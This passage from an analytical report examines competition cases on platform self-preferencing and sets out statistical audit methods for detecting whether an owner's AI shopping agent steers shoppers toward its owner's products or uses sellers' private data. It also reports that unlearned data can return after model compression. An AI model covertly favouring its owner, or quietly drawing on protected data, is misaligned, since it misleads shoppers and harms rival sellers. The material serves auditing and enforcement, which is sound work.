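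European law does not have to decide what the right ranking would be. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google and Alphabet v Commission (Google Shopping)* (2024) explains that the test was whether Google treated results differently because of their origin rather than their content. The assumed 100% rating in the Buy Box case fails the same test.

But this test works best when the company has written a separate rule for itself. Kakao Mobility's acceptance rates applied to every driver, and a ranking by predicted sales applies to every product. In such cases an authority has to show that the rule favours the company despite looking equal, and that the company has no good reason for it.

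### Showing harm to competition

The Naver shopping case and the American states' claim about services such as Yelp both ran into difficulty at this point. So did part of Google Shopping, since the General Court annulled the finding of abuse in general search.

The journal article *Discriminatory Leveraging Plus* summarises the European standard as discrimination plus potentially exclusionary effects, judged in context. South Korea's Supreme Court sets a stricter standard. According to Kim & Chang, the lower court reasoned that anti-competitive effects "cannot be entirely ruled out", but the Supreme Court said the KFTC must establish a specific concern.

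The two systems may also differ in how they treat causation. In Europe the Commission must prove that the conduct caused the effect, but it doesn't have to model what would have happened without the conduct. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that the Commission can start from a correlation between the conduct and changes in the market, and support it with other evidence, such as reports from customers and suppliers. The company can then offer its own account of what would have happened.

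A dispute in Google Shopping shows how much depends on that account. Suppose a comparison shopping site would normally get 1,000 visits a day, but loses 600 to Google's demotions and another 100 to the boxes at the top of the page. Google argued that each practice was lawful by itself, so a comparison that removed only the boxes was enough to undo the combination. In this example, that comparison would show a loss of 100 visits. The General Court required a comparison without either practice, which would show a loss of 700, and Google's appeal on this point failed.

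Commitments let an authority close a case quickly, but they leave open whether its theory of harm was right. The KFTC took this route in a 2025 case about Google's bundling of YouTube Music with its video subscription. Between June 2018 and August 2025, YouTube Music's share of users in South Korea rose from about 6% to 38%, while that of the local leader, Melon, fell from about 60% to 23%. Wolters Kluwer notes that people may have preferred Google's service. The KFTC did not have to settle this question, and the process took about half a year.

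### The cases nobody found

The table can't show how common undetected abuse is. If 100 companies ran platforms in the dual role, the public would hear of five cases whether ten abused their position and authorities caught half of them, or fifty did and authorities caught a tenth. The table also can't show whether favouritism in display is more common than misuse of data, because the favouritism is easier to notice.

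The known cases may also make the problem look worse than it is. Authorities concentrate on very large companies that rivals have complained about, so the share of these companies found to have broken the law is weak evidence about platforms in general. The European Commission also closes a significant number of formal abuse investigations without a finding, and these attract much less attention than a fine of €2.42 billion. *EU enforcement policy on abuse of dominance* (Dethmers and Blondeel) examines how often the Commission abandons abuse cases, how they begin and how long they last.

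Official figures on how long cases take leave out the time before anyone complains. The European Commission (2024) evaluated its procedural rules and counted from the formal complaint or its own first investigative step, whichever came earlier. In Google Shopping, this leaves out almost two years.

Research on the chance of detection mostly concerns cartels. *Probability of cartel detection in Spain* explains that if a cartel has a 20% chance of being caught in any year, a fine must be at least five times its yearly illegal profit to deter it. By the same formula, a 5% chance would require a fine of at least twenty times that profit. The EU's auditors warned in a *Special Report* that the effect of fines also depends on how long investigations take, and that the Commission had not evaluated whether its fines deter companies.

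The cartel estimates probably don't carry over to platforms. They usually come from the lifespans of cartels that authorities caught, so they miss any that stayed hidden. A cartel member can also confess in return for leniency, whereas a company that misuses its own database has no partner to report it. Authorities in these cases depend on complaints, former employees and their own inquiries, so the chance of detecting hidden data use may well be lower.

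### How an AI agent compares with a ranking system

Kakao Mobility's taxi dispatch is probably the system in the table most like an owner's agent. A rival can look up its own place in a search engine's list, but a dispatch system sends one taxi, and an agent may recommend one kettle. Drivers could at least count their calls, but a seller whose kettle isn't recommended has no count of the agent's conversations and may never know that anyone asked for a kettle. Complaints about agents may therefore come later than the complaints that started several of the cases in the table, or not at all.

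An agent's answers also vary between conversations. If an agent recommends its owner's kettle in 60% of conversations and an equally good rival's in 40%, a complainant can produce a screenshot of it recommending the owner's kettle, and the company can produce one of it recommending the rival's. Foundem's fall was easier to document because its pages stayed far down the search results for years.

Earlier algorithms also changed often. Amazon periodically changed the weights in its Featured Offer algorithm, and Naver changed its ranking dozens of times. But each of Naver's changes had a date and a known value, such as the factor of 0.975, whereas a new version of a language model can change thousands of recommendations in ways its developer did not plan. For example, the position bias of Gemini 2.5 Flash changed between versions. Amazon replaced Rufus after about two years, and of the rulings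 in the table, only the WhatsApp order clearly took less time, so the version of an agent that did the harm may no longer be running anywhere when a court hears the case.

In Google Shopping and Naver, investigators found written rules that treated the company's own service differently. An agent may have learned from past sales to favour its owner without any such rule. That makes intent harder to prove, but not impossible, because someone still chooses the training data, writes the instructions and decides which version to release. If a company tested two versions and kept the one that sold more of its own products even though its recommendations were worse, the test records would resemble those of Naver's 2013 simulation of equal treatment.

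The reasons an agent gives could make some cases easier. South Korea's Supreme Court thought shoppers would not take Naver's default order as a pure measure of quality. That would be harder to argue when an agent tells a shopper, "This is the best kettle for your trip." An authority can check that claim under consumer protection law, as the Australian court did with Onavo's app-store listings. But an agent can also describe a kettle accurately and leave out that the agent's owner earns more from selling it. The agent's stated reason also may not be why it chose that kettle.

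## How to test whether an AI agent favours its owner

An AI agent's answers vary between conversations, so a few screenshots can't prove that it favours its owner. An auditor has to compare many conversations that differ only in something that matters to the owner, such as the brand name on a kettle. This is fairly easy if the auditor controls what the agent sees. Getting that control is harder, and so is showing that the tested agent is the one customers use.

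### Decide what a fair agent would do

An auditor could require the agent to recommend whatever best fits the user's request, or to treat equal offers equally. If the owner and a rival sell identical kettles at the same price, an agent that always picks the owner's kettle meets the first standard but not the second. An agent that picks at random between identical kettles priced at €25 and €40 treats the sellers equally but serves the user badly. The auditor should choose the standard before the test and decide how large a difference would count as favouritism. Otherwise the two sides will argue about what counts as favouritism after the results are in, as Coupang and the KFTC did.

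Whoever judges which option best fits a request must not know who sells each one. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) broke each request into separate requirements, such as a colour or a maximum price. An AI model then checked every search result against these requirements, with website names and addresses removed. The model agreed with human judges about as often as the judges agreed with one another.

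### Choose the requests

In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) audited the product advice of ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. They collected 2,528 requests for buying advice from public records of chatbot conversations, and tested 117 that concerned physical products, keeping the original spelling. The typical request had eight words. The Autorité de la concurrence instead had an AI model write 350 shopping questions, which its staff then reviewed. Real questions show how little people usually say, but the people in the public records were unusually interested in technology. Invented questions can cover any product or type of user, so an auditor would do best to use both kinds.

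The auditor should also test follow-up questions. For electronics and appliances, the French authority asked a second question about prices at French shops, and the agents then relied much more on shops and price-comparison sites. An auditor who asks only which kettle is best could miss the agent's choice of seller, which matters most to an owner with a retail business.

### Change the name, the position and the profit

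The first matched test changes only the seller's name. Song and colleagues took pairs of products that met the same requirements, kept their titles and descriptions, and swapped the websites they appeared to come from. They showed each version in both orders, which takes four runs per pair:

| Run | Shown first | Shown second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kettle A, owner's name | Kettle B, rival's name |
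| 2 | Kettle B, rival's name | Kettle A, owner's name |
| 3 | Kettle A, rival's name | Kettle B, owner's name |
| 4 | Kettle B, owner's name | Kettle A, rival's name |

Each kettle is shown twice under each name, and each name appears twice in each position. If the agent chooses the kettle with the owner's name in 60% of runs, neither the kettles nor their order can explain the result.

An agent may also recognise its owner's products without seeing a name. When Song and colleagues hid the names and addresses, the models' preferences became weaker but did not disappear. The auditor should therefore run the same test on features that the owner's products tend to have, such as delivery from its warehouses.

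The second test changes only the order of the products. With eight kettles, the auditor runs the same request eight times, moving every kettle along one place each time so that each appears once in every position. This shows how much the agent favours the top of the list, which matters most if the owner also decides the order.

The third test changes only the owner's profit. Suppose the owner earns €2 on its €27 kettle, and the auditor changes that profit to €8 in the data given to the agent or its ranking system. The product and its price stay the same, so the shopper gains nothing if the agent recommends the kettle more often. An increase would therefore be strong evidence of steering. Finding no increase would be weaker evidence that the agent is neutral, because the company may have trained it on past recommendations that already favoured profitable products.

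*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that models almost always chose well-known brands when products were otherwise identical, but that this preference disappeared with any difference in quality. Song and colleagues found a preference that persisted even when the other product was better. They paired a product from a website the model liked with one from a website it avoided, and made the second product meet one more requirement. When the model chose only one of the two, it typically took the worse product 68% of the time. When the better product came from the website it liked, it took the worse one 2% of the time. The results may differ because one study tested brands and the other websites.

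An auditor can measure how strongly an agent favours its owner by raising the price of the owner's kettle until the agent chooses it only half the time. If that takes a €3 increase, the owner's name has the same effect on the agent's choice as a €3 discount.

### What if the owner's offers are better?

The owner can reply that the agent is right to consider the seller's name, because the owner's kettles may arrive sooner or break less often. The name test makes the descriptions identical, but it doesn't remove differences in what the agent believes about each seller. In the study by Song and colleagues, 11 of the 12 models gave Amazon an above-average score in shopping, although Amazon developed none of them.

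An auditor can give the agent missing information, such as price, and see whether it still favours its owner. When a product's price was missing, the models tested sometimes assumed that a website they preferred would be cheap. Adding the same price to both products reduced the preferred website's share in all five models, by between 3 and 28 percentage points, but the share stayed above half in each. An auditor could also make delivery times and return rates equal. If the agent still favours its owner when all of these are equal, better service is unlikely to explain the preference.

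Another check is to give the same task to agents with no tie to the owner. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, did this with models that write software and have to choose a cloud service. They calculated:

excess preference = share choosing the provider's own service − share of unaffiliated models choosing that service

If Amazon's model chooses an Amazon service in 50% of tasks and unaffiliated models choose it in 35%, the excess is 15 percentage points. If the service is simply better, both kinds of model should choose it more often. Six of the ten affiliated models had a statistically significant excess, which reached 18.8 points. In longer projects with several steps, it reached 39.2 points. The comparison doesn't show that the companies intended this. It is also weaker for shopping, because a marketplace owner's agent may know about returns and late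 deliveries that an unaffiliated agent cannot see. The owner holds those records, so it is reasonable to ask for them.

An agent that correctly learns that its owner's products are usually better may keep favouring them after rivals have caught up. Song and colleagues trained three small models on pairs of products in which an invented shop had the better product 80% of the time. The models then chose that shop in 70% to 75% of tests in which both products were equally good. The models also had an existing preference for Amazon, which they chose 54% to 63% of the time. Training on balanced pairs reduced this to about half, so a company that finds such a bias may be able to correct it.

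### Repeat the runs and record the version

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked every question three times, usually about two hours apart. When they compared two ChatGPT answers to the same question, on average only 18% of the products named in either answer appeared in both. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the count treated "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Two ChatGPT answers differed from each other about as much as ChatGPT's answers differed from those of AI Overviews, so an auditor who asked each system only once could easily mistake random variation for a difference between the systems.

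The auditor should record the date, account settings and model version for each run. The version is not always visible. ChatGPT did not show logged-out users which model was answering, and researchers who asked it could not verify the name it gave. Repeating a fixed set of requests every week can reveal unannounced updates. The auditor should test again after any update, because biases can change between versions. In the experiment by Allouah and colleagues, the position bias of Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed in a new version.

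### How many trials are enough

Suppose the agent recommends a kettle in 50% of runs under a rival's name, and the auditor wants to detect a rise to 55% under the owner's name. The number of independent trials needed under each name, or in each "arm" of the test, is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.50 and p₂ is 0.55. Setting z₁ to 1.96 gives a 5% risk of a false alarm if the name makes no difference (the significance level). Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size if it exists (the power). The result is 7.85 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 trials per arm.

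Repeated trials with the same kettle are not independent, because an agent that likes a kettle will tend to choose it again. With *m* trials per product and a correlation of ρ between them, the number becomes:

n(clustered) = n · [1 + (m − 1) · ρ]

With ten trials per product and a correlation of 0.1, the auditor needs 1.9 times as many trials, or about 2,970 per arm:

| Rise to detect | Independent trials per arm | Ten trials per product, correlation 0.1 |
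|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 385 | 730 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,560 | 2,970 |
| 50% to 52% | 9,800 | 18,600 |

Running more trials on the same few products can't make up for testing too few products. If trials of the same product have a correlation of 0.1, even endless trials with one kettle give no more information than ten independent trials, so detecting a rise to 55% takes at least 157 different products per arm. That number assumes that each arm has its own products. In the name test, the same products appear under both names, which usually reduces the number needed, unless the name matters much more for some products than for others. A small pilot can estimate the correlation.

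An auditor who tests 40 product categories separately at 5% significance should expect about two false alarms even if the agent is fair. Song and colleagues adjusted their results for this problem.

### Check the agent's reasons against its logs

If the agent says it chose the owner's kettle because that kettle is lighter, the auditor can check the log to see whether the agent had seen both weights. The auditor can then change the weights so that the rival's kettle is lighter and run the request again. If the agent still chooses the owner's kettle and cites its lid instead, weight did not decide the choice.

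The sources an agent cites are also an incomplete record of the pages it retrieved. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used OpenAI's API, the interface that lets other companies' software send requests to its models, a search returned 37 pages on average and the answer cited three. In the French test, ChatGPT consulted Reddit for 87% of first questions but almost never cited it. A log of the retrieved pages shows what the agent could have used, but to learn whether a page affected the recommendation, the auditor has to remove it and repeat the request.

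### Three levels of access

| Access | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| A shopper's account | What customers see, and how often the agent recommends the owner's products | Whether the name or profit caused the choice, because the auditor can't change the offers |
| A test interface that accepts the auditor's own offers | The effect of name and position, and of profit if the agent receives that figure | What the agent told real customers, or whether they use the same system |
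| Internal logs and the power to rerun decisions | What the agent knew in past conversations, and whether its choice depended on the owner's interest | Whether the logs are complete, or what the company intended if no document records it |

Rerunning past conversations is the most informative test because it uses real requests. Suppose the agent recommended its owner's products in 600 of 1,000 past conversations. The auditor reruns all of them many times, half of the time with the owner's name removed. If the agent recommends the owner's products 60% of the time with the name and 50% without it, about 100 of the original recommendations probably depended on the name. Houpis plans a similar comparison of Amazon's older tools, with and without sellers' data. An auditor can rerun the conversations only if the company has kept the old model, its instructions and the offers it was given.

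The interface an auditor tests may differ from the one customers use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each question to ChatGPT's website and, a fraction of a second later, to OpenAI's API. The two answers shared 12% of the sites they displayed, whereas two answers from ChatGPT's website shared 26%. The lower overlap suggests that the API was not a reliable substitute for the website, although the models behind the two may also have differed. The French authority also used APIs and acknowledged this limit.

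*Agentic AI* (2026) points out that outside audits are limited when the platform controls experimental access. A company could, deliberately or not, give auditors a version without the adverts or personal history that affect real recommendations. The auditor should therefore also send a sample of requests through ordinary accounts and check that both versions recommend the owner's products equally often.

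### Owner's agents and outside agents

A test of a marketplace's own agent should include products the marketplace doesn't sell. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models a platform that chooses two of three products to host and earns commission only on those. A matched test of only the two hosted products could show equal treatment even if the agent never mentions a better third product.

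According to the same paper, Amazon's Alexa for Shopping can also fill a basket and make routine purchases, so the auditor should test whole shopping sessions. In the software study, once a model had chosen its provider's service, it used that provider again in up to 90% of later files that did not require it. An agent that has put the owner's kettle in the basket might likewise add the owner's filters and cups.

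With an outside agent, the auditor must separate the marketplace's influence from the influence of whoever pays the agent's provider. The first matched test should change only which seller or platform pays a commission and how large it is. The second should change the page, because a platform can sway an agent through rankings and badges, as *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes. The auditor can show the agent a copy of the marketplace's page, then the same products in random order without badges. If the agent's preference for the marketplace's products disappears, the page caused it. If the preference remains, the agent itself or a payment to its provider is the more likely cause. The auditor must also check whether any shop has blocked the agent.

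### The legal right to test

Outsiders who automate a shopper's account may breach the marketplace's terms. Amazon can still use its terms to restrict access, even after the appeals court ruled for Perplexity. The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms and search engines, gives researchers a firmer basis for access to data from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms* lists Amazon, AliExpress, Shein, Temu and Booking among these services.

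*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide by the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two ways researchers can seek data from companies. Under Article 40(12), they can ask a company directly for publicly accessible data. This data is of little use for testing agents, because agents' conversations with customers are private. Under Article 40(4), researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data.

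The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of data that researchers can request. Those that would suit an audit well include data used to personalise recommendations, results of experiments with new features, records of changes to content moderation systems, and the prices and quantities of goods sold. A company's commercial objections may affect how it provides the data, for example by limiting access to a secure environment, but they do not automatically justify refusing. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding, so a rival seller cannot use this route to investigate a marketplace.

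The main limit is that researchers can only request data to study "systemic risks" in the EU or the measures against them, and an agent that favours its owner's products is not obviously such a risk. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues count risks to consumer protection in online purchasing as systemic, so a study of whether an agent misleads shoppers may be more likely to qualify than one about lost sales. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) notes that researchers must also specify the data they want without knowing what the company holds. Companies now have to publish catalogues of their data, but these need not be complete. Because the right is to data, it probably doesn't let researchers make a company rerun its agent's decisions.

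The procedure began in October 2025. By 20 May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests but none had obtained access, according to *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). One of the first requests, described in AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, concerns an AI feature in Google's search engine. Researchers could similarly request data on the assistant in Amazon's store.

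The legal position is less certain for outside agents. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), and the additional duties apply by January 2027. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that these duties cover ChatGPT's search function, but that it is unclear how far they cover conversations that don't search the web. OpenAI will also have to publish a repository of its adverts, which could help an auditor choose which sponsored products to test. Agents with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU normally fall outside these rules.

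The Autorité de la concurrence published the questions, data and code from its experiment so that others could repeat the test and improve it. The authority had modelled the experiment on an earlier study by PEReN, the French government's centre of digital expertise. It also warned that the method may soon be out of date, because agents are starting to receive product catalogues directly from shops instead of searching the web.

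## How to test whether an AI agent uses data it should not

Suppose a marketplace owner's purchasing agent orders 400 folding kettles, prices them at €26.80 and sells nearly all of them. The agent may have used sellers' private sales records, or it may have read the public best-seller list, matched a rival's price or been lucky. An auditor can detect favouritism by comparing an agent's recommendations, but can't tell from a good price or product choice alone which data the agent used.

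Even a long run of good choices is weak evidence that an agent misused data. A 70% success rate over 100 launches would be suspicious if public data allowed only 50%, but nobody outside the company knows that limit, and a better forecasting model might reach 70% from public pages alone. An output reveals misuse only if it contains something no public source holds, as when an assistant tells a shopper a seller's exact refund rate. In most cases, the auditor has to trace the data inside the company.

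### From the database to the decision

The auditor first needs a map of data sources (data lineage) that links every figure the agent can read to the records it came from. A table called "expected weekly demand" might contain totals computed from sellers' sales, so an agent blocked from the sales records could still read the totals. Amazon says it has reviewed the data inputs of its automated retail systems. But a company's own map omits any source the company overlooked, so the auditor should also trace a random sample of inputs independently.

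The auditor then checks which employees and systems have permission to open each source. AI agents make this harder because they can call other software. An agent that can't open sellers' records may still be able to use a forecasting tool that can, so the auditor also has to check the permissions of every tool the agent can call.

Access logs record who opened which data, and when. They would show if an employee had looked up data on one firm's car-boot organiser. They are less useful when a system reads every seller's records each hour for a permitted purpose, such as detecting fraud, and passes its results to other systems.

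The company should therefore also save what went into each decision, including the model version, its instructions, the data it retrieved and the replies from other tools. If the file on the kettle order contains a seller's refund rate, the agent had access to protected data when it decided, but it might have ordered the same kettles without that figure.

An auditor can also plant marked test records that should never influence the retail side. Suppose the auditor adds 20 invented kettles with similar public pages to a copy of the marketplace's database. Ten, chosen at random, have private records showing 900 sales a week, and the other ten have records showing five. If the agent proposes to stock eight kettles, all from the high-sales group, chance is a poor explanation because it would produce that result about once in 2,800 tries.

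If the agent ignores the marked records, that is weaker evidence of compliance. The system may skip test accounts or use only category totals, where 900 extra sales among 90,000 make little difference. The auditor must also keep the invented sales out of public best-seller lists, or the agent could learn about them legitimately.

### The replay test

A replay test checks whether protected data changed the agent's decisions. The auditor restores the model, instructions and data from the time of a past decision, then reruns the decision without the protected data. Houpis plans to do this with Amazon's older tools.

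Because an agent's answers vary anyway, the auditor also needs to rerun some decisions with all the data in place. In this invented example, the auditor draws two separate random samples:

| What the auditor changes | Decisions rerun | Decisions that differ from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 10 |
| Removes sellers' private data | 1,000 | 30 |

The z-score expresses the gap between the two rates as a multiple of the variation that chance would normally produce:

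z = (p₁ − p₀) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)]

Here p₁ is 0.03, p₀ is 0.01, and p is the combined rate in both samples, 40 in 2,000, or 0.02. The result is 0.02 / 0.00626, or about 3.2. If the private data made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about once in 700 tests. An auditor who reruns the same 1,000 decisions both ways needs a different formula, one that compares the two outcomes of each decision.

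This result is strong evidence that removing the data changed some decisions, with a best estimate of 20 in every 1,000 (95% confidence interval roughly 8 to 32). But the agent may have reacted to the gaps in its input rather than to the loss of information. To rule this out, the auditor can replace each seller's figures with those of a similar seller instead of deleting them.

The z-score also doesn't measure how much the owner gained, because the 20 changed decisions might concern slow-selling spare lids or the most popular kettle in the shop. It doesn't establish a breach either, because a marketplace may use sellers' data for some purposes, such as running its warehouses. The auditor has to read the changed decisions to find out which products they concerned and whether the owner was competing with sellers when it made them.

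If the test finds no difference, the effect may be too small for the sample to detect. Detecting a rise from 10 to 15 changes per 1,000 would take about 7,750 decisions in each sample, with the same 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detection as in the tests for favouritism. Protected data may also have influenced the agent before it made any of these decisions.

### What training leaves behind

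Suppose the owner trains its purchasing agent on three years of sellers' sales and then blocks the agent from the database. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, and blocking access doesn't undo those changes. If the agent has learned that folding kettles sell best in May and that few people pay more than €29, it can still order them in April and price them at €28.90. The replay test would not detect this, because the agent no longer reads any protected data that the auditor could remove.

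A US settlement over rent-recommendation software sets separate rules for training a model and running it. RealPage sells the software to landlords, and the US government alleged that it relied on private information from competing landlords. RealPage settled without admitting this. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) distinguishes "Runtime Operation", when the software recommends a rent, from "Model Training", when RealPage creates or adjusts the underlying model. It gives RealPage 180 days to stop using most private data from other landlords' properties at runtime. For training, RealPage may use such data only if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. RealPage must also retrain its models on data that meet these limits. In a July 2026 filing, the Justice Department refers to the judgment as entered.

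The age limit makes sense for rents, because last year's rent is a poor guide to today's. It would protect marketplace sellers less, because a record of which products failed can save a competitor money for years.

The American Antitrust Institute (AAI, 2026) asked how much competitors' data RealPage may still use at runtime. The judgment's definition of other landlords' data excludes anything a landlord types into the software about a property it doesn't own. The judgment bars RealPage from training on such data, however old, but the runtime ban does not cover it. The government replied that the settlement fully resolves the problem (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*).

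### Training records, clean retraining and memorised data

To find out what a model learned from, an auditor should start with the company's training records, which list the data sets used for each version. These records can prove that a model was trained on seller data, but they can rule this out only if they are complete. They should also cover training data generated by older models. If a company trains a new agent on thousands of sample decisions from an agent that was trained on seller data, the new one can learn some of the same patterns without receiving any seller's records.

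Retraining from a version that predates the seller data is the most reliable way to remove what the model learned from it. This takes fairly little computing for a small forecasting model. For a large language model, the amount depends on when the company used the data. If it used seller data only in a final round of training, it can repeat that round without the data, but if it used the data from the beginning, it has to start again.

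The auditor can then have the old model and the clean one make the same decisions. Because training involves chance, two clean models will also disagree on some decisions, so the auditor should train a second clean model to measure how much they disagree. Even a clean model may benefit indirectly from sellers' data if it is retrained on the retail arm's own sales history, which reflects products the arm once chose using that data.

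An auditor can also test whether a model has memorised records. Before training, the auditor adds an invented seller record containing a random code to the data. After training, the auditor compares the probability the model assigns to that code with the probabilities it assigns to 999 other random codes. If the planted code ranks highest, the model was probably trained on the record, because this would happen by chance only once in 1,000 tests. But a model can learn that kettles sell best in May without memorising any individual sale, so a model that passes this test may still have learned from sellers' data.

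### How reliable is machine unlearning?

Machine unlearning means adjusting a trained model so that it no longer uses certain information, without retraining it from scratch. It costs much less than retraining, but recent research shows that the information can return when a company compresses the model.

Companies often compress language models by quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a few values. Four bits per weight allow only 16 values. If unlearning has changed a weight by less than the gap between two values, the weight will usually round to the same value as it would have without unlearning. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) estimates that unlearning changes each weight in one common model by about 0.000001, while the gap is about 0.00084. At those sizes, only about one weight in 840 would round to a different value. *QUAIL* (2026) found that more than 99.9% of weights kept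 the same rounded value under standard methods, and that compression restored over 80% of the forgotten knowledge in some settings.

*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods on a language model with eight billion weights. Some of the resulting models passed the check for forgotten content at full precision, but the content came back after four-bit compression. It did not come back after eight-bit compression. No method combined thorough forgetting, a useful model and resistance to compression.

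Newer unlearning methods hold up better after compression. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that its method kept memorisation low after four-bit compression. On a set of books, the scores for remembered text and facts fell slightly, but on news articles the score for remembered facts rose from about 19 to 29. The method in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) also made forgetting substantially more durable while keeping the model about as useful. But *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026), from the same month, still describes many methods as vulnerable.

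Besides compression, further training can often restore forgotten information, according to *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025). The study also found that unlearning works partly by drawing a model's attention away from certain key words, so it tested whether emphasising those words in a prompt would restore the information.

These experiments mostly measure whether a model can still reproduce particular texts or facts. A pattern drawn from millions of sales is harder to remove, because no single record contains it. An auditor who accepts unlearning instead of retraining should at least test the compressed version the company uses, and compare its decisions with those of a model that never saw the data.

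### Orders to delete models

The FTC has avoided this problem in several cases by requiring companies to delete their models. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, which had collected Facebook users' data, to delete algorithms that came "in whole or in part" from that data (Mintz, 2024). In 2021 it gave Everalbum, a photo app, 90 days to delete models developed with improperly obtained user data. One commissioner called this a course correction, because the agency had previously let violators keep technology built on such data (Gesser, Rubin and Gressel).

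The FTC later applied the remedy to the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, the location-data company X-Mode and the software company Avast, according to Locke Lord (2024). These cases concerned individuals' biometric, location and browsing data. The RealPage settlement and the European Commission's instructions to Meta address situations closer to a marketplace's use of sellers' data, but both call for retraining rather than outright deletion.

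Read literally, the "in whole or in part" standard could require a company to destroy a model trained on a billion records because a hundred of them were improper. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* notes that authorities and litigants now seek this remedy in a wider range of cases, and discusses when it suits the harm. An authority could require a company to delete a model if sellers' data clearly changed the model's decisions, or if the company can't separate what the model learned from that data. In other cases, the authority could accept retraining.

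Deleting data also comes too late to undo the benefit of having used it. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave about three million user photos to the AI company Clarifai. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that Clarifai certified in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos, after OkCupid settled with the FTC. Clarifai also deleted the facial-recognition models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing.

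The FTC may now be less likely to order companies to delete data and algorithms. On the day the agency announced the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said such deletion is among the measures "viewed as the more extreme", though he added that all options remained open (Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*).

### Do Amazon's commitments cover a trained agent?

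This is a question of interpretation because the definitions in Amazon's British commitments do not mention training. The ban on non-public seller data, as published by the CMA, applies to any "systems, algorithms, or tools" that make automated retail decisions in competition with sellers, even if they combine that data with other data. An AI agent that sets Amazon's own prices or orders its stock clearly fits that description.

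It is less clear whether a model's weights count as seller data. The definition covers aggregated and processed data and data derived from sellers' use of the marketplace, so weights are arguably a very processed form of sellers' records. The commitments also forbid circumvention "by any act or omission", which could cover an agent trained on the records just before the ban took effect. Amazon could answer that the definition lists prices, sales, refunds and similar data, and that a model that takes none of these as input does not use them. It could add that the ban began only after a six-month transition and did not require Amazon to discard existing models.

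Training a retail agent on protected data today would probably breach the ban, because training is itself a use of the data for retail decisions. It is less clear whether the ban covers continued use of a model trained before it took effect. The RealPage judgment avoids this uncertainty by explicitly addressing training and requiring the company to retrain its models.

When an assistant recommends a kettle to a shopper, it is not making one of the five types of retail decision the British text covers. But Amazon may use seller data to run features such as product search only if this does not disadvantage sellers compared with its own retail arm, and an assistant that systematically favoured Amazon's kettles could fail that condition. The definition of protected data excludes data from a customer's visit that do not come from a seller's offer or a transaction with a seller, so a shopper's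 wish for a kettle nobody sells is probably unprotected.

The type of device matters less because the European Commission treats its commitments as applying regardless of device, but this does not show whether a trained model still uses old data.

### Who checks, who pays and what to keep

Amazon pays the monitoring trustee who checks its commitments. To limit the conflict of interest, the British commitments require that the regulator, the CMA, approve the trustee and that the form of payment not affect the trustee's independence. The trustee may not work for Amazon or its competitors during the mandate or for a year afterwards. Amazon also pays for a technical expert chosen by the trustee, and the CMA can overrule Amazon if it rejects that choice.

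These rules reduce the risk of a biased audit, but a trustee who hopes for similar work from other companies may still hesitate to challenge the company being audited. In the RealPage case, the US government chooses the monitor and can ignore the company's candidates. A marketplace could likewise pay into a fund that the regulator uses to hire the auditor.

The British trustee can examine Amazon's algorithms and databases only as far as the job requires, and has none of the regulator's investigative powers. Amazon must give notice of relevant changes to its Buy Box rules, but not of experiments. A similar exception for AI agents could leave a large gap, because a company may test many versions on real customers before it officially releases one.

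Sellers need protection from the audit too, because the auditor handles the same private figures that the retail arm should not see. It is safest for the auditor to run the tests inside the company's systems and take out only the counts, such as 30 changed decisions out of 1,000. The trustee reports to the CMA twice a year and may not speak publicly about the results. Publishing the counts would let sellers judge whether the ban works without exposing anyone's sales.

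The CMA's text also requires the trustee to destroy confidential information when the mandate ends, unless questions about compliance are still open. That protects sellers, but a court may need the evidence years later. The company should therefore keep the models and decision files for as long as someone could still bring a claim, with restricted access and without shoppers' names where possible. At a million decisions a day and 50 kilobytes per decision, the files would take up about 18 terabytes a year, which is little for a large marketplace. A smaller company could keep a random sample, plus every decision to enter a seller's market.

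Replaying a few thousand decisions costs little compared with retraining a large model or delaying its release. A company that stops using sellers' data may also forecast demand less accurately and run out of stock more often. A replay test can help estimate the loss of accuracy by comparing forecasts made with and without the data to actual sales. This would also show how much of the retail arm's accuracy came from its sellers' records.
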